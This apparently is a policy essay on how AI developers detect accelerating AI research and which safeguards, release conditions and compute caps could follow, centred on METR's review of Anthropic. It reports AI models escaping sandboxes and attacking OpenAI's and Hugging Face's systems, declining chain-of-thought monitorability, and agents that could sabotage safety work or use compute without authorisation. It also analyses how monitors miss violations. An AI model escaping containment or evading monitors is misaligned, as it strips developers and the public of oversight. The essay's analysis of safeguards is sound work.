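METR has made the most thorough attempt so far to measure a company's pace of progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined AI's effect on research at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. However, Lorica's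 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

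The result also depends on whose models METR counts, and the figure falls to 1.4 when every developer's models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

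METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's public time horizons also suggest a speed-up, since they now double every 3.6 months, compared with a little over six months in earlier years. That is at least 1.7 times as fast, though the comparison is partly between different tasks.

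Anthropic's threshold of 2 is almost exactly in the middle of METR's range. Even after eleven weeks of work inside the company, the evidence makes it about equally likely that Anthropic's observed pace had or had not doubled by October.

The threshold also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. METR's evidence is more one-sided on these conditions. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That would be enough for Anthropic's rule, which does not require AI to cause all of the doubling. METR also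 found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause of the speed-up and its analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has to trust METR on the second half of the test. Anthropic says the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable explanation.

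### Faster researchers as an early sign

A company might get earlier notice by tracking how much AI speeds up its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers must speed up a great deal before progress doubles.

In Anthropic's example, a doubled pace means 81-fold growth in a year. If compute still grows by its usual factor of three, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three times their normal pace. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra accounts for this with a simple economic model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace then takes nine times the labour.

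Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty in the first step. Keeping up the faster pace takes more labour as the easy ideas run out, so the present figure may be about ten. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra considers the calculation very uncertain, and the conclusion depends heavily on how strongly compute limits research.

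If the model is roughly right, researchers would work two or three times faster well before overall progress doubled, so a developer could use their speed as an early trigger. Kwa (2026) tried to infer that speed from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merge. By the second quarter of 2026, they were merging eight times as much per day as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. But this estimate depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

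Surveys are no better. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and framing, and the difficulty people have judging their own speed-up. A developer could use staff speed-up to decide when to look more closely, but it is too weak a signal to justify halting development.

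In Cotra's model, if each gain in ability speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Triggering the safeguards a few months late would then use up much of the time left to act. In the same model, though, labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, so the acceleration could fade if AI's help stopped increasing.

### Anthropic declares its threshold met

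Anthropic's public position changed within three months. In its August 2026 risk report, the company judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had less confidence in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer measured further gains.

The private version was less reassuring, with a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's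 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

The next changes came in Anthropic's share prospectus, whose successive versions Zinner compared. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later. Cotra, who was not involved in the project and had not seen the redacted material, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

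Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November because of the progress it expected. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the declaration concerned the direction of the company's research.

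So the trigger worked early, because Anthropic acted on an expectation instead of waiting until the pace was clear from past results. But nobody outside the company can check the decision. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR was unable to discuss the forecasts it had seen. The forecast seems credible mainly because the announcement was unwelcome news for a company about to sell shares. However, companies also have legal reasons to disclose risks in a prospectus, and a developer without that pressure might have stuck with a more convenient forecast.

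The declaration has had fewer consequences than its importance might suggest. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company was still evaluating the implications and promised further reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for a set of company plans when the threshold is crossed, but does not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic had finished part of one plan beforehand. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded on 19 October that the company's automated search for ways around its safeguards had met the goal of at least matching the outside hunters it pays to find them.

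In February, Anthropic had given up its pledge to pause. According to Semafor, the older policy had a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and asks instead for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's early trigger therefore gave the company more time, but its policy does not require it to use that time to stop.

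### A common way of measuring the pace

Anthropic chose its own baseline, index and forecasts, so outsiders can learn little from its threshold about how it compares with other developers. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a shared minimum that every company could apply in the same way. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they try to estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. AI research has no single route to harm that they could put into such a calculation, so they use the rate of progress instead.

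In Anterola and colleagues' method, an auditor quantifies AI progress, establishes a baseline trend, and then determines whether a new model breaks that trend. They describe the resulting threshold as a floor that covers the threshold language of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

METR's work at Anthropic follows roughly the same steps. For the first step, METR got 1.9 by counting only Anthropic's models and 1.4 by counting everybody's. The baseline matters just as much, because Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest it has sustained without significant help from AI, and including a slow period would exaggerate the acceleration. The last step requires deciding how sure the auditor must be. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves little doubt that the trend has changed, but it doesn't establish whether the pace has doubled.

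A shared procedure would stop a company from choosing the index, the baseline and the standard of proof after seeing which ones keep it below the threshold, though this uncertainty would remain. It would also let an auditor test several developers at once and notice when one company's figure reflects a quirk of its own index. Any developer that provides the data can have its pace measured this way now, but making the result binding would require an oversight body with the power to audit and penalise companies.

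### Failing to rule the threshold out

A developer can also add safeguards once it can no longer show that a model has not crossed the threshold, rather than waiting for evidence that it has. Three standards of proof give three different results when applied to METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic.

| Standard of proof | The trigger goes off when | Result for a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that the pace has doubled | The low end of the interval (1.5) reaches 2 | Not triggered |
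| Best estimate | The central figure (1.9) reaches 2 | Just short |
| Unable to rule a doubling out | The high end of the interval (2.8) reaches 2 | Triggered |

The last standard would also have triggered the safeguards earlier. In the private August report, Anthropic found it plausible that its research had passed the factor of 2, and METR found the same for the mid-July models. That was about four months before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

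The standard of proof also affects how hard a developer tries to measure. If the safeguards apply only once a company is confident that its model has crossed the threshold, a company with poor tests can carry on because its estimates stay too uncertain. If it must instead rule the threshold out, the same uncertainty sets off the safeguards, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests. This incentive becomes the second rule's main attraction as tests stop working near expert level.

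Anthropic's policy worked this way until February 2026, with mixed results. It required a written case about the risks of misaligned goals for any model that crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work. Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed this threshold, and reported the same for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic addressed the difficulty without treating it as a crossing. When it launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. These reports cover the risk that a model could undermine the company's work or its oversight. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4 and published the model's sabotage report. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and thought that Anthropic had generally represented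 its evidence clearly.

Growing doubt led Anthropic to do much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, without anyone having to settle whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. This is the best evidence in favour of the approach. The report gave outsiders something specific to criticise, and Anthropic wrote it before the question became urgent.

But Anthropic alone decided how much doubt was too much. Its assessment of Opus 4.6 had become so subjective that a stricter reader could have concluded that Anthropic had not shown the model was below the threshold, as its 2025 rule required. Two weeks later, the company replaced AI R&D-4 with a higher threshold, so the question no longer had a formal consequence. Anthropic said it rewrote its rules because safety depends on all developers, and nothing shows that the difficulty of assessing Opus 4.6 caused the change.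 Still, a developer that can raise a threshold when it becomes hard to rule out has not really accepted the burden of proof.

The other drawback is false alarms. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed that their catastrophic risks were low. If failure to rule out a crossing had required a halt, Anthropic would have had to halt over models that neither organisation considered very dangerous. The halt might still have been worthwhile because of what those models were helping to build. But once a company can't rule out a crossing for one model, it usually can't for the next, so later models would usually set off the trigger too.

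That makes the rule better suited to measures a company can keep in place for a long time, such as outside review, closer monitoring and sabotage reports. A best estimate of the pace is a more sensible trigger for a halt, provided it includes expected progress and the developer has fixed the index and baseline beforehand. The two-month time horizon could serve as a backstop, in case self-interest leads a company to keep its own figures below the threshold.

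### Who makes the decision

None of these triggers will work well if the developer alone decides whether it has been met. The safeguards are burdensome, the evidence is ambiguous and, as METR's range for Anthropic shows, a company can often defend either answer. An outside body can measure time horizons most easily, at least for public models. Measuring the pace of progress requires internal data. Whether a developer has failed to rule out a threshold depends on whom it has to convince. METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, but the policy did not make METR's opinion decisive.

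Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It has moved partway toward this. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

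Such access solves only part of the problem. METR could see the data, but it could not show the public most of what persuaded it, and it had no authority to declare the threshold crossed. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Less confrontationally, the developer could name an evaluator in advance, give it the internal data and agree to accept its estimate as final. The evaluator could then keep commercial secrets confidential and publish only its estimate and whether the threshold had been crossed.

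## What the strongest safeguards are, and what would let development continue

Developers have written far more about the abilities that would trigger their strongest safeguards than about the safeguards themselves or what would allow them to be lifted. The strongest measure in any of the frameworks is a halt to development. Short of that, a developer could secure its models better, monitor them more closely, limit the research those models do, or argue in writing that they are safe.

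### What a developer could do

Protection against theft has the clearest scale. RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a company could probably keep out. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand those states' top-priority operations.

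In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), explains that the lower levels correspond to ordinary commercial practice. Above level 3, people disagree about whether a company can keep a determined state out at all, or for how long. The higher levels would also be very expensive for small developers. A company of 30 people might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security.

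A developer can also isolate a model during training and testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes keeping research-stage models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. Sandboxes usually use software to contain the model. Physical isolation is stricter, because the machines have no connection to an outside network.

Once staff start using the model, the developer can oversee its work by keeping logs, running automated monitors, reviewing its output and requiring permission for risky actions. The developer can also limit how much research the model does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable, with an independent auditor checking the figures.

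Another option is a safety case, an idea from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case doesn't make a model safer by itself, but to write one, a developer has to explain why its other safeguards are enough.

The effect of a halt depends on what stops. A developer could stop training new models but keep using its existing ones for research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which delaying a pre-training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. If most progress comes from AI improving algorithms, a halt that lets this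 research continue would do little to slow progress.

### What the frameworks require at the top

OpenAI's halt at Critical lasts until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, this lets OpenAI end the halt just by writing the standard down. Elsewhere, the same framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. This is stricter, but OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently". A group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has had to choose safeguards for a Critical model once, when Astra reached that level in cybersecurity, but it has not published a Critical standard for AI research.

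The safeguards at High also have a gap, which matters if a developer moves the halt from Critical to High. For cybersecurity, a model at High needs safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. For AI research, High requires only security controls, although a research model would do most of its work inside the company. OpenAI says it may also require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or above.

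Google requires a safety case for models that reach its AI research levels, but it may choose specific measures after a model reaches the level, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. It can also apply less than the recommended RAND security level if it judges a lower level adequate, for instance because other developers use that level for similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, they could all stay below RAND level 4.

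The written case in Anthropic's 2025 policy had to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to "acceptable levels", according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. The current policy uses company plans and risk reports instead.

So each company has used a word such as "sufficient", "adequate" or "acceptable" instead of a number. Some vagueness is reasonable, since nobody has built these systems yet. But it leaves the developer to decide what counts as enough at a time when it badly wants to continue. Commitments to halt development have also become less common. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting in all three policies it compared, but Anthropic has since given up its pledge to pause.

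### Four minimum safeguards

The most concrete list of safeguards for automated AI research comes from outside the companies' frameworks, in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). The paper followed a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. The paper's authors work at both Chinese and Western institutions, which makes their agreement more notable.

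| Minimum safeguard | Deadline | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of training, testing and safety work | AI agents automate most internal research and engineering | Agents sabotage safety work, for example by falsifying experiments |
| The developer can detect agents seriously misusing computing power | The same | Agents run training or research that nobody authorised |
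| The developer quickly tells its home government about potentially catastrophic risks | AI agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Governments learn of new dangers too late |
| Security can stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI itself from taking critical software | The same | Stolen or escaped models go on improving |

The first deadline arrives when a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. OpenAI may already be past it. If agents do three days of work for every human day, as OpenAI claims, giving them up would remove three quarters of the company's total work. That calculation treats an agent's day of work as equal to a person's, which probably overstates the agents' contribution.

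The second deadline is harder to recognise. It arrives when AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues count capabilities as catastrophic if they could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They are very unsure whether such rapid improvement will happen, so this deadline may never arrive.

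Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as communication tools rather than triggers, so anyone using them as triggers would have to work out how to measure them. They also warn that most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A developer that starts work on security against states only when it reaches the trigger threshold will not have that security for years. It would need either to start much earlier or to halt development until the security is in place.

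None of the four safeguards is a halt to development. The list also includes little guidance on what a developer should do if it misses a deadline. Painter's answer, like that of early frameworks, is to stop advancing capabilities until the protections are ready.

### Which safeguards still work on stronger models

A developer that acts at the last measurable threshold is preparing for models it can't test properly, so it needs to know which safeguards depend on people understanding what those models are doing.

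| Safeguard | Must people understand the model? | What changes as models get stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to training and capabilities research | No | Nothing, as long as the halt lasts |
| Physical isolation | Not until people use the model's work | The work becomes harder to check |
| Security against outside thieves | Mostly not | Theft becomes more rewarding, and thieves may have better AI |
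| Cap on computing power for AI-run research | Only to decide what counts as research | The same chips produce more progress |
| Software sandbox | Partly | The model gets better at finding flaws in the software |
| Monitoring and review | Yes | There is more work to check, and it is harder to judge |
| Safety case | Yes | Developers can no longer argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities |

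Sandboxes have already failed to contain AI models. In its July 2026 cybersecurity tests, OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The July models had fewer safeguards than usual, so the breach doesn't show that the full set would have failed. But if today's models have escaped a sandbox, a developer can't expect it to hold much stronger ones.

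Physical isolation is more robust because it doesn't depend on flawless software, but it protects people only while the model's work stays inside. A company builds an automated researcher to use its results, and once engineers copy its code into the next training run, safety depends on whether they can tell good code from sabotaged code. The company could keep the model fully isolated by never using its work, but for the company that would be little different from a halt.

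Review also gets harder as the amount of work grows. Suppose agents produce three days of work for each day a staff member works, and checking the work takes a third of the time needed to do it. Staff would then spend their whole day checking. If the agents doubled their output, staff could check only half of it. Clymer and colleagues reduce the burden by asking staff to understand only the safety-critical details. But they say developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it, which rules out the easiest way to keep up.

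Automated monitors can handle much more work than people can, but they have to improve as the number of agents grows. If a monitor catches 99% of serious violations, ten out of every thousand get past it. With ten thousand attempts, it would have to catch 99.9% to keep the number at ten. A more capable agent could also do more damage with each violation that gets through, so even holding the number at ten might not be enough.

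One common form of monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until it dismissed them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they briefly mention that Korbak worked on finding out why this reasoning had become harder to monitor in Astra-class models. They don't say how much harder, but it is a warning that a stronger model can be harder to monitor than the one before it.

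Safety cases have a similar problem. Painter observed in 2025 that developers' arguments relied on their models not yet being good enough to do the dangerous thing. Above the last measurable threshold, a developer can no longer argue this, and has to argue that its controls would stop a model that tried to cause harm, or that the model would not try. Painter thought that such arguments might not yet be technically possible for automated AI research.

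Some safeguards designed for human-level systems would therefore work better than others on stronger ones. The halt would still work, and physical isolation would work as long as nobody used the results. Security against thieves might last for a while. Monitoring, review and safety arguments could fail without anyone noticing, and these are the safeguards that let a company keep using its models. This is a serious problem for the strategy, because a developer that installs its best safeguards at the last measurable threshold and continues development would need further evidence that they still work on each stronger model.

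### Why a trigger needs a release condition

Later models will normally set off the same trigger. If the safeguard is a halt, higher test scores will not end it, because they would only mean a more capable model. A halt is therefore a permanent ceiling on AI capabilities unless it has a release condition, which is something the developer could show that would let development continue.

Anyone who wants a permanent ceiling should argue for it openly. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the danger of never restarting is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Grace also thinks stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries more about the restart and considers it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position.

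Grace is probably right that society would not give up advanced AI forever by accident. For a single company, the greater risk is that the halt ends too soon. A company that can't satisfy its own rule has a strong reason to rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. It may also resist admitting that the trigger has gone off, because it doesn't know what would let it continue. A clear release condition gives the company a reason to admit it and work on meeting the condition.

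Amodei reverses the burden of proof, saying Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Development can continue under uncertainty with this rule, whereas a release condition stops it until somebody shows that the condition has been met. Clymer and colleagues come closer to a release condition for AI that can rapidly improve itself to the point of causing extreme catastrophes. They call for caution until somebody has demonstrated that society could withstand catastrophic attacks, but they set no test for this, and no developer could meet the condition alone.

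### A convincing safety case

A more common proposal is to let a developer continue once it has made a convincing safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a later goal, because new abilities emerge with each generation and make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power stations.

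*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Westover expects companies would carry on dangerously with official approval.

If Westover is right, the rule's effect depends almost entirely on the auditor. A strict auditor would reject every case and halt development, while a lenient one would accept a weak case, so the rule would restrain nobody. Outsiders can find fault with a developer's argument, as METR did when it judged that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, but nobody has yet shown what a sufficient argument for a much stronger model would look like.

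Westover also objects that a rule about deployment can act too late. A company might discover better algorithms while it waits for approval, and thieves could steal and use them even if the company never released a dangerous model. A release condition should therefore cover research and security as well as the finished model. This makes the condition harder to write, but it isn't a reason to do without a safety case.

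### Whether people can still monitor the model

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, but the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

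A threshold based on monitoring has an advantage over one based on ability, because a developer can see that its monitors are failing without knowing how intelligent the model is. The same measurement could be used to stop development when monitoring became inadequate and to let development continue once the developer had restored adequate monitoring. The developer would also have a strong reason to invest in better monitoring.

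Testing the condition would still take a lot of work. A developer could stage violations and count how many its monitors catch. But even if the monitors catch all of *n* independent violations, the developer can be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 3/*n* of violations of that kind. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 staged violations, all of them caught, and ruling out one above 0.1% would take about 3,000. Staged violations also include only the kinds of misbehaviour that people think of testing, and a stronger model may misbehave in ways they have not imagined.

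OpenAI has not said how good monitoring must be, or whether the rule applies during training, internal use or both. Constantin points out that the proposal also leaves open who would check that companies obey the limit and what would happen to one that did not. With these gaps, a company could call almost any monitoring system adequate. Monitorability dropped in Astra-class models, but without a minimum standard nobody can say whether those models would have passed.

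### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's proposal avoids the problem of proof by requiring a waiting period. A company that develops a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

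A fixed waiting period is easy to check, and it gives evaluators time to study a model before it helps build the next one. But research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model from 60 days earlier has a horizon about a third shorter than the newest model's, and a model from 14 days earlier has one about 8% shorter. If progress sped up and horizons doubled every month, a 60-day wait would mean working with a model whose horizon was only about a quarter as long as the newest model's.

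Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are median figures from a model with wide uncertainty. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the proposed wait would gain much less time than that. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that holding capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would gain a year.

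Anthropic has begun with a shorter version. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. For the sake of argument, Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total 84 days, but Gould and Bostock's model gives a delay of only 37 days because work continues during each wait. Lifland, however, thinks the experiment would be good practice for longer waits.

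Amodei's wording doesn't specify how large an improvement must be to count as "significantly greater". A company could make the same progress by releasing a series of small upgrades, none of which triggered the wait. In his estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement, so a rule that covered only large ones would probably gain less time. It is also unclear what counts as research. A new model might write software for safety experiments, and engineers might then use that software to speed up capabilities work.

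The wait also ends automatically, whatever the evaluators have found, unless the agency extends it, so it delays the use of a model without requiring anyone to show that using it is safe. The agency could make the wait a release condition by extending it, but only if the law says what the agency must look for. For example, the agency might extend the wait until the developer had shown that its monitors worked on the new model, which would combine Amodei's minimum delay with OpenAI's test.

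## Limiting compute instead of capability

Safety cases, monitoring tests and waiting periods all require somebody to judge a finished model. With a limit on training compute, a developer can check before training starts whether a run will exceed it, by calculating how many arithmetic operations the run will need. But compute is only an input, and the same amount produces a more capable model each year.

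### Counting the operations

For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

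An outsider can get a similar figure from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. If the chips average 40% of full speed, 10,000 of them need about 13 weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can check the total without seeing the model's design, but no comparable check exists for a claim about what a model can do.

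People still disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage. When they wrote, later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

The argument for leaving out the later stages has become much weaker since 2024. In July 2025 the AI company xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at the scale of pre-training. If the two stages are equally large, counting only pre-training leaves out half the total. That half also matters more here, since reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is probably a large part of why models have become so good at programming.

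Counting all compute towards the limit, including compute for safety experiments, would give a developer close to the limit a reason to run fewer of those experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that a counting rule must be hard to game without discouraging responsible risk management.

### Reporting lines, test schedules and hard caps

Existing laws use compute mainly to decide which developers must report to the government. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither law prohibits developers from training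 a model above its threshold.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used compute to decide when to test. It called for a round of tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Anthropic's example of an ordinary year has ninefold growth, at which rate a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. If the pace of progress doubles, it takes less than four months. Tests therefore become more frequent when progress speeds up, unlike tests held every six months.

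The policy's sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, so a developer that tested on time would still have a factor of 1.5 left when the next test came due. That is about two months of ordinary progress, or one month at double the pace. Effective compute was a sensible basis for scheduling tests, but Anthropic could not use it to tell how far away the danger was, because the company could not predict what a sixfold increase would bring.

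A hard cap goes further and forbids the training run. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for stopping runs above a set compute limit. Chips would have tamper-proof limits on their operations or need a licence to keep running. A registry would track them from factory to data centre, and export controls and production quotas would restrict supply. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to tests of dangerous abilities as a trigger because such tests miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They admit that some of the hardware is not ready.

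The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit below what the leading models of 2024 used. It would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, because people could still find ways to do more with the permitted compute.

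A badly placed compute threshold does much more harm as a cap than as a trigger for reporting. If a reporting threshold is too low, the developers of some harmless models have to file unnecessary reports. A cap that is too low blocks useful models, and one that is too high allows the model it was supposed to prevent.

### What a fixed cap lets through

Suppose a developer's model crosses the last measurable threshold and regulators cap all later training runs at the compute used to train it. Algorithms keep improving, so the same amount of compute will produce a better model next year. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *H* months, then after *T* months a training run at the cap can produce a model that would have needed 2^(*T*/*H*) times as much compute when the cap was set.

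The first three rows of the table use Epoch AI's range of 4.5 to 14.3 months for pre-training and its central estimate of about eight months. The last row uses a 27-fold yearly improvement in algorithms, which is what doubling the pace of progress would require in Anthropic's example.

| Compute needed halves every | Equivalent limit after one year | Equivalent limit after two years | Monthly cut needed to offset this |
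|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5% |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 8% |
| 4.5 months | 6.3 times | 40 times | 14% |
| 2.5 months (progress at double pace) | 27 times | 729 times | 24% |

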